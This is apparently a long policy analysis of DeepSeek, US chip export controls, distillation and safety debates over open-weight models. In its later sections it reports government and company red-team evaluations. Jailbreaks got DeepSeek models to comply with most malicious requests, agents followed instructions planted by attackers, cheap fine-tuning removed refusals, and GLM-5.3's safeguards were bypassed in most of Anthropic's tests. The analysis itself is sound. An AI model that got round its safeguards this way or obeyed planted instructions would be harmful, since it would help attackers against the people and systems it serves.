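DeepSeek's figure for V3 was about $5.6 million. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, it was cheaper than the trend on all three assumptions, by anywhere from about 10% to a factor of four. Amodei judged that V3 was worse by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so an American developer could have reached V3's level for half the cost of reaching Sonnet's. After adjusting for this, V3 is right on the trend if Sonnet cost $30 million, and 1.4 to 2 times cheaper than the trend if Sonnet cost $50 million.

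Amodei's own calculation was harsher on DeepSeek. He multiplied a fourfold saving by two because he judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, and said that a model eight times cheaper would have been normal, which made DeepSeek "on-trend at best". But a fourfold saving takes a full year, and by his own dates DeepSeek trained V3 only seven to ten months after Sonnet. The doubling for quality matters even more, and it relied on a chief executive's judgement of a competitor's model against his own company's. In DeepSeek's tests, the two models performed about equally well.

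So V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but its saving was far short of the hundredfold some people imagined. That is enough for Amodei's argument, which depends only on efficiency improving for everyone.

### Why he thought the controls mattered more

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all tasks would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips. If China could get them too, both countries would have such AI, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They might then turn this into a lasting lead, because AI systems could help build better ones.

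He did not think DeepSeek had shown that smugglers could defeat the controls. The company reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion. He argued that a trade of that size can stay hidden, but that one of $10 billion or $100 billion is much harder to hide. Smuggling has since grown beyond the size he thought easy to hide. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

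The essay's figure of 50,000 chips is a weak point. Amodei inferred from it that DeepSeek was not much shorter of compute than American laboratories, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. According to the July 2026 minutes, however, DeepSeek had the equivalent of only about 20,000 Hopper-generation chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Both figures could be right if DeepSeek had earlier relied on chips belonging to its parent hedge fund, but they are hard to reconcile. If the minutes are accurate, the controls were probably more effective at constraining DeepSeek than Amodei thought, and it is more plausible that scarcity drove the company's efficiency.

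### Replies to Amodei

Amodei had a commercial reason to want the controls, because Anthropic sells access to a closed model and competitors with fewer chips are weaker. He had argued for the controls before R1 appeared, and most of his reasoning can be judged without considering his motives. His commercial interest matters most for his claims about Sonnet's cost and how far V3 fell short of Sonnet, which readers had to take on trust.

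Some open-source supporters thought Amodei's conclusion did not follow from his analysis. A community article on Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO* (2025), summarized him as saying that R1 was nothing exceptional, that nobody should fear DeepSeek, and that the government should tighten restrictions "just in case". These positions are compatible, because if V3 was an ordinary point on a trend he already expected, it gave him no reason to abandon a policy he had based on that trend.

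A Chinese AI engineer made a better objection in a rebuttal translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer compared AI to energy or cloud computing, where several countries build capacity and none keeps a monopoly, and argued that export controls might change the pace but would not shut China out. Amodei would accept the point about pace, since he claimed only that a temporary lead might become permanent. They disagree about whether a lead of a year or two is decisive, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

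Some safety advocates worried instead that the controls would speed up a dangerous race, because a government that believes its rival wants a lasting monopoly on powerful AI has strong reason to hurry and little reason to accept limits. Amodei's essay gave them grounds for concern. The usual safety argument for a lead is that the leader can spend the extra time making its systems safe, but he suggested that the United States might use its lead to build still more capable systems. Supporters of the controls can reply that two evenly matched countries would race at least as hard, and that a leader with no close competitor can at least choose to slow down. Whether the controls help safety then depends on whether the leader would make that choice.

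Another safety-minded objection was that Chinese spies could steal the best American models. Chips would still matter, because a thief would need many of them to run a stolen model for millions of users or agents.

Amodei's trend also implies that chip controls can only delay the spread of a specific dangerous ability. In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, he said he expected several companies to start producing models of V3's quality very cheaply. At his rate, an ability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in three years. Controls could still preserve the leader's advantage over everyone else, which may satisfy hawks but does less for safety advocates who worry about terrorists getting that ability.

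### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more open and efficient?

Some statistical evidence suggests that the controls changed Chinese AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examined four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further revision in December 2024. It counted forks on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to use or change it.

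The study used difference-in-differences. For each event, it measured how much forking of projects related to language models changed over about five weeks, and compared the change among Chinese developers with the change among Americans. Any trend affecting both groups should cancel out. The study also compared these projects with unrelated ones to allow for a general rise in Chinese activity. Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group, a difference of 0.131.

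The main problem is how the researchers identified Chinese developers. GitHub's public records do not reliably show where a developer lives, so the researchers used the time of day. They assigned forks made before 18:00 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC. If the researchers did not convert them, the "Chinese" group covers 18 hours of each day, including the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. Because that group covers three times as many hours as the American one, it will also tend to show larger absolute changes.

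The five weeks after the last event, the rule of 2 December 2024, also include DeepSeek's release of V3, so developers may have been responding to the model rather than to the rule. The CHIPS Act is a doubtful example of a restriction on China because it mostly subsidised American manufacturing.

Jin and colleagues also found more Chinese research on saving compute after the 2022 controls, which is more relevant to the Brookings argument. But their chart shows the gap between the numbers of Chinese and American papers on these subjects. Chinese AI publishing was growing quickly overall, so the number of Chinese papers would probably have risen without any controls. A change in the share of papers about efficiency would be better evidence.

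The researchers describe their results as consistent with a shift towards openness under pressure, and the data support little more than that. Forks measure interest in open models, not their quality. All four events came before R1, so the study could at most help explain the conditions in which DeepSeek worked.

### How much compute does China have?

If the controls work, China should be short of chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images and worked out from the count how much electricity the computers could draw. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were there.

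The estimate for the Chinese site is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, or more than a million H100-equivalents. Even at the top of the interval, the Chinese site would have about an eighth of that. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

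The gap in production is larger still. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. In a longer report, Epoch AI expects one of Huawei's bottlenecks to ease, the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which is the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and should have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine.

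These estimates are good evidence that controls on chipmaking equipment limit what China can produce. They are weaker evidence of how much compute Chinese developers can use, because developers could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies were renting about 12 times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site.

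### How far behind is China?

Amodei put DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind in January 2025. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap has narrowed, but there is no sign that it has grown much either. This counts somewhat against the expectation that the controls would push China steadily further behind.

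A lag in months can be misleading, though, because six months represents a bigger difference in ability when models improve faster. DeepSeek's own estimate of its lag was also more pessimistic. According to the July 2026 minutes, it believed it trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, a developer would need about 26 months to make up a twentyfold difference. By this rough measure, DeepSeek's lag was 8 to 14 months shorter than its computing power would predict.

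Good engineering could explain some of that, and so could copying.

### Why distillation complicates the inference

In distillation, a developer trains one model on answers from another, usually stronger one. An American company may spend vast amounts of compute teaching a model to reason well. If a Chinese company can collect enough of that model's answers, it gets part of the benefit without buying the chips. A short lag behind American models would then reflect Chinese access to the results of American compute, and the Chinese company might still be badly short of chips when it tried to do something new.

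There was little evidence that DeepSeek had distilled American models in January 2025, when OpenAI said it suspected DeepSeek of doing so and Amodei declined to take a position. By September 2026, American security agencies were accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale.

Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other records. The review found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated methods to train models on American ones, partly to make up for the chips they could not buy. This practice, known as distillation, is not illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American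 ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Stronger evidence came when American companies made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, Z.AI had presumably been relying in part on answers from American models.

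One delayed model and an anonymous source are not enough to show how much effect the export controls had. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 that month, building on an existing model a quarter of the size, and said a new design let it perform like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

### Whether to sell the H20 and H200

In 2025, the Trump administration had to decide which chips Nvidia could export. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to satisfy the October 2023 rules. Amodei had wanted to ban it, noting that it was weak for training but good at sampling (producing answers). The distinction between training and sampling mattered less after R1, because training by reinforcement learning requires a model to produce many answers to each problem.

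In April 2025, the administration required licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales and, as Jin and colleagues note, left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. It reversed course in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

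These decisions divided people who all wanted the United States to beat China. Those who favoured denying China chips saw every chip sold as a contribution to Chinese AI. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that selling three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as 37 data centres like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia.

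Others wanted to keep China dependent on American technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that if Nvidia left the Chinese market, Huawei would take it, use the revenue to improve its chips, and then compete with Nvidia around the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Sixteen months later, the House China committee announced its report on Chinese open models with a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies addicted to its technology.

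The two sides disagree about what Chinese companies do when they cannot buy from Nvidia. The ban helps Huawei if they buy its chips instead, but it reduces China's total compute if Huawei has none left to sell and they go without. Evidence from 2026 favours the ban's supporters. Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded its supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). While this shortage lasts, Nvidia's sales to China mostly add to the country's stock of chips, and Huawei is not close to taking over foreign markets.

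Supporters of sales have a better case over the longer term. Developers write software for the chips they have, and a shortage of Nvidia chips gives them a reason to learn Huawei's system. According to the DeepSeek minutes, the company was working closely with Huawei and using a programming language of its own to reduce its reliance on Nvidia's software. It expected most of the remaining software problems to disappear within a year. But more sales might not have prevented this shift, since the same minutes show that DeepSeek was making it even as most of its Nvidia-equivalent capacity was arriving. Chinese officials had also been discouraging companies from buying the H20.

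### The rule on remote access

In November 2026 the administration moved back towards denying China access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on renting chips, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It added, rather unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

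A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a government measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so a customer can't stay below the limit by spreading its work across several sites.

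DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have been about 2.7 times this limit, because an H800 scores the same as an H100 on this measure. The 512 chips DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero would have fallen below it. A Chinese company that already had a strong base model could therefore still rent enough chips to repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiment.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

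In the same document the Bureau formally removed most of the January 2025 diffusion rule, including its category for model weights. The administration was tightening controls on chips while dropping a general control on weights, which fits the movement among hawks towards supporting American open models. Officials still kept some control over models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its closed models.

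### What would settle the question?

The best evidence that export controls fail would be a Chinese model that matches the newest American ones, built with a small, verified amount of compute and without training on American models' outputs. R1 did not meet this standard, since it came out after o1 and outsiders could not verify how many chips DeepSeek had or where all its training data came from. A developer could come closer by using only Huawei chips and letting outsiders inspect its records and training data.

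To show that the controls work, researchers would need to compare developers who lose access to chips with similar developers who do not. The November rule might allow that comparison. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. If Moonshot slows down while Chinese companies with enough domestic chips keep their pace, the loss of chips is probably the reason.

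OpenAI and Anthropic were strengthening their defences against distillation at the same time. If every Chinese developer falls behind in 2027, hawks will credit the chip rule and the companies will credit their own defences. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how much each developer had relied on rented chips and how much on answers from American models. Chinese developers have little reason to publish the second figure.

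## How safety advocates responded to capable open models from outside the United States

Many safety advocates who wanted limits on open weights had assumed that only American companies were likely to publish a dangerous model, and that an American restriction would therefore be enough. R1 did not ease their worries about open weights, but it made American restrictions a much weaker way to address them.

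### The case against publishing powerful weights

Once developers publish weights, they can no longer watch for misuse or withdraw the model. They also lose the ability to repair a safeguard that fails, as the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, explained in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, is also easy to undo. AISI found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could remove safeguards within minutes, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. Fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose can also weaken its safeguards, and standard tests often miss the change.

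These problems make each other worse. Developers of open-weight models have to get the safeguards right before release, because afterward they can't watch how people use a model to discover mistakes, or recall it to fix them.

### What R1 changed

Suppose an American company builds a model that would help criminals, and the government stops it from publishing the weights. If nobody else can build an equally capable model, the restriction prevents all the misuse that publication would have allowed. If a foreign laboratory publishes one six months later, the restriction prevents six months of misuse, plus any later misuse that people use the delay to prevent. American companies that wanted an open model will then probably download the foreign one, an outcome many China hawks wanted to avoid.

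In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei said he didn't think current models such as R1 were "literally dangerous" as sources of bioweapons information, but that they might be later that year or the next. R1 still mattered because it showed that a foreign laboratory was able and willing to publish a model close to the frontier.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, its model with advanced hacking abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, Anthropic judged that Zhipu's open model GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. The figure counts vulnerabilities found rather than fixed, and it comes from Anthropic's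 account of its own programme. But defenders would have had no head start if the company had published Mythos Preview's weights in April.

### Chips and testing

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei argued for chip controls on safety grounds. He said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be ahead, though he admitted that this plan might be futile. He worried less about competition between American companies, because one law could bind them all.

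Governments have since measured gaps much shorter than two years. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). In July, AISI found that the leading open models trailed by four to seven months on cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An American developer that stopped for six months would use up most or all of a lead that size. Amodei could reply that the controls had been too loose, but he would still lack the buffer he wanted.

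Both governments also tested open models from abroad. They don't need the developer's cooperation, because their staff can download the weights and run the model themselves. The main objection is that the tests often come too late. For example, AISI planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 once its weights were public, when a bad result could warn people but not stop the release.

Warnings are still useful to people who protect banks and hospitals. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) discussed a June 2026 alert from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren read it as a sign that the agencies no longer believed they could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe also called for a debate less focused on denying attackers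 access.

### Openness below a threshold

Some safety advocates objected only to publishing the most dangerous models. Amodei told ChinaTalk that open models were "fine up to some certain scale", and that he had told the Senate so in 2023. He did not want China to obtain a very powerful American model, whether through theft or publication, but he wasn't concerned about less powerful ones.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed tiers of openness based on risk. Developers would publish a model only if they had credible evidence that they could effectively reduce its dangers. They argued that a single rule for all open models would make little sense because some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times as large as others. They also warned against treating the lack of a catastrophe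 so far as evidence of safety.

Their standard is hard to meet for a dangerous model because a developer can hardly prove that its safeguards will survive fine-tuning. The developer can instead try to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. In practice, the proposal is therefore close to a limit on capability, which somebody has to set, test for before release and enforce.

R1 causes the most trouble for enforcement. American or European regulators have little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou that gives its model away. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Licence terms are not much help either. Meta prohibited military use of its open models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes.

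A threshold also leaves the most powerful models with the companies that sell access to them. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute said the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power. Some safety advocates also fear that concentration, so for them a threshold makes it worse while reducing another danger.

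Zhipu gave the threshold idea some support in August 2026, when it first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected partners and delayed publishing the weights because of the model's hacking abilities. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Zhipu also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but it soon published the weights, and anyone who runs them on a private server can leave those systems out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking.

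### Controlling hardware instead

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued in *The Open Weight Paradox* that restricting open models may move the danger elsewhere. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips, which leaves much of the world dependent on models it can download. If governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and suppliers outside Western rules.

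His evidence is mostly about other kinds of restriction. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in violation of export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These examples make his prediction plausible, but they do not show what people do when they cannot download a model.

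Gomes also points out that fine-tuning can defeat the safeguards of closed models. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with ten training examples and for less than 20 cents. That is a fair warning to any company that sells fine-tuning, but the company can inspect the examples, change the service and cut off the customer, while a developer who has published the weights can do none of this.

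His alternative is to build controls into chips, which would produce verifiable records of what they were running. An international body would oversee the system, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear material. This could work for the largest models, which need data centres, but it would do little about the smaller versions that, as Gomes notes, people already run on ordinary computers. Older chips would also lack the controls, and the system would need China to add them to Huawei's chips.

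### Limits that would include China

Other safety advocates did not accept that the United States had to race China. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei told those who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to find stronger evidence of danger. He thought the existing arguments were far too weak to make two rival powers stop. He had also heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when the American government tried to discuss AI safety.

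That same month, the Centre for Future Generations published recommendations alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. It called on governments to agree on the risks of advanced AI and start work on common standards. The governments did not reach a shared approach to safety. The summit's declaration had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign it. The declaration endorsed open-source AI without addressing the particular risks of the most advanced models.

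A much more prominent appeal, a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that companies under intense competitive pressure were using AI to speed up AI research. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

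The request was for tools that would make a slowdown possible, rather than for a slowdown itself, and it did not directly concern open weights. People could sign it without giving up the race argument. The day before, Anthropic had published a statement in which Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States.

A slowdown by American companies alone could make the open-weight problem worse, because Chinese developers would catch up sooner and defenders would have less time to prepare before a dangerous ability became available for download. An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover the laboratories that publish their models, and each government would need some way to check that the other was complying. In 2025 Amodei guessed that treaties might make things "10% safer", and thought that was worth having.

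### Tests of DeepSeek's models

Some safety tests measure what a model can do, and others measure how readily it refuses. The distinction matters especially for open weights, because users can remove refusals.

Anthropic tested models by asking them for bioweapons information that people could not easily find through Google or in textbooks. According to Amodei, DeepSeek's model did the worst of "basically any model we'd ever tested", with no blocks at all. He gave no scores and did not describe the questions, and he was judging a competitor. The result suggests that DeepSeek had put little work into making its model refuse such requests, but it does not show that publishing the weights caused the weakness, since the model would have answered the same way if DeepSeek had kept them private.

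In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, dated 30 September 2025, the US government's CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. It sent them openly malicious requests, worded with a common jailbreak to get round their refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

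The developers' safety training differed greatly. This doesn't show how open and closed models differ in general, because DeepSeek was one company and others could train their open models more carefully.

### Tests of Zhipu's models

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was harder to misuse in some ways. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public methods for hijacking an agent worked on it. So weak refusals are not inevitable in Chinese open models. But GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten practical tasks in developing an attack, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI also warned that users who host the model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

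The capability tests used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. CAISI scored models by how many milestones they reached towards a working attack on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Anthropic used the same benchmark for GLM-5.3 but counted only complete attacks, so its figures are not comparable with CAISI's. Vonk (2026) gives Anthropic's figures in *Open weights, no brakes*.

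| Tester and measure | Zhipu model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: milestones reached on the Chrome flaws | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | 57.2% |
| CAISI: security puzzles solved | GLM-5.2: 39.3% | 65.6% |
| Anthropic: complete attacks on the Chrome flaws | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Anthropic: full takeover in 100 open-source tasks | GLM-5.3: 4% | 6% |

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos Preview, and chance could explain the gaps of six attempts and two tasks. The improvement over the previous version matters more, since GLM-5.2 scored zero on the 100 tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

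Longer simulated attacks were harder for the open models. AISI built a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so a real, well-protected company would be harder to attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model.

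Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against its own safeguarded models. Vonk estimated that removing the safeguards altogether would cost about $1,200, while two House committees estimated a few thousand dollars in their November report. A criminal group could easily afford either amount.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings, but others support the main one. In its own assessment on 17 September, CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In the report's foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the two committees' chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

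GLM-5.3 is not typical of open models. Zhipu deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer with other priorities could publish a model that is equally good at writing business software but worse at breaking into it. Defenders can also use a model's ability to find vulnerabilities. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a breach at Hugging Face as an example of open models making cyber defence easier.

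### Removing dangerous material from training

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, less dangerous before release by removing cyberattack material from its training data. CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, which scored 32% on the Chrome milestones, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

This kind of protection has an advantage over refusal training because a user can remove refusals to uncover an ability the model already has, but must teach the model any knowledge it never learned. The protection also stays with the weights, unlike a system that screens requests on the developer's servers.

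Filtering has limits, however, because a model can probably work out much of the missing material from general programming skill, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to keep. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) described the benchmark results of Moonshot's model as incredible, so it evidently kept plenty of general ability. Filtering might work better for biology, where a model may depend more on specialised facts. Moonshot's decision is evidence that open developers can take a precaution that remains in effect after release, but a more capable model could make up for what was filtered out.

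### Who changed their minds

Amodei changed his emphasis more than his beliefs. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he had long thought it important to keep the United States ahead of China but had not talked about it before. He still accepted open models within limits, and in July 2026 Anthropic stated that it had never advocated banning them. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was a bigger step because he was so doubtful about cooperation with China, though even in 2025 he thought the United States should try to cooperate.

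If Uren read the Five Eyes alert correctly, the cybersecurity agencies changed their minds about whether they could contain hacking abilities, but did not decide that the abilities were harmless. AISI likewise still described the risk of publishing dangerous models as irreversible, though it also said open weights had real benefits.

Nathan Lambert, the open-model advocate behind the ATOM Project, reconsidered his position more publicly than most. On 6 October 2026, he noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Zhipu published its weights. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly attributed attack is fairly weak evidence, because investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and a month is not long to prepare a serious attack.

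Later that month, software makers disclosed a series of critical flaws that people began calling Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thought reports of overstretched emergency responders seemed to show that the system was working. The episode is weak evidence against open weights in particular, because closed models can also find serious flaws, as defenders using Mythos Preview had already shown.

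## Why AI companies changed their positions

OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia all changed how they treated open models after R1, and each had a different business to protect. OpenAI sold access to closed models, Meta earned its money from advertising, and Nvidia sold chips. Their executives talked about American leadership and wide access to AI, and their positions usually suited their companies too.

### OpenAI from January to August 2025

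OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a question about releasing model weights during a Reddit Q&A on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release. He replied that OpenAI was discussing the idea and that he personally thought the company had "been on the wrong side of history here", though some colleagues disagreed and a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority (Willison, 2025). The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the remark to DeepSeek, which that answer did not mention. But according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*, Altman also said in the same session that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

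Six weeks later, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and compared building on its models in critical infrastructure with relying on Huawei. He pointed out that Chinese law can require DeepSeek to hand over user data, but such a legal duty is weaker than state control. He also suggested that data centres in friendly countries might have to ban Chinese equipment and models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether this would cover every Chinese model.

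In the same document, Lehane called the choice between open and closed AI a false one and wanted both built "on American rails". OpenAI therefore supported American open models while proposing limits on Chinese ones, much as some China hawks later did.

After R1's release, OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before most people had heard of the company, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. OpenAI, for example, already wanted the right to train on copyrighted material. It now argued that America would lose the AI race without that right, because Chinese developers would use the material anyway.

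On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use and modification. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, as Goldman (2025) reported for Fortune. The larger model ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and nearly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, on core reasoning tests. The smaller model needed 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

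OpenAI gave its political reasons for the release in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). It described AI models as "a form of soft power" and said that capable open models would encourage undecided countries to build on American technology. It also said the release fitted the White House plan, which had appeared 13 days earlier. The plan cannot explain why OpenAI began the work, since Fortune was already writing about the company's turn towards open source in April.

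OpenAI stopped publishing its language models after GPT-2, citing safety, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China*. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure what an attacker might do with the larger model. It fine-tuned the model on biology and cybersecurity data until the model no longer refused requests in those fields, then tested its capabilities. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that even this version did not reach the level the company classes as high capability, and that three independent expert groups reviewed the method. Some safety advocates similarly accept open models below a threshold, but in this case OpenAI set the threshold and ran much of the testing itself.

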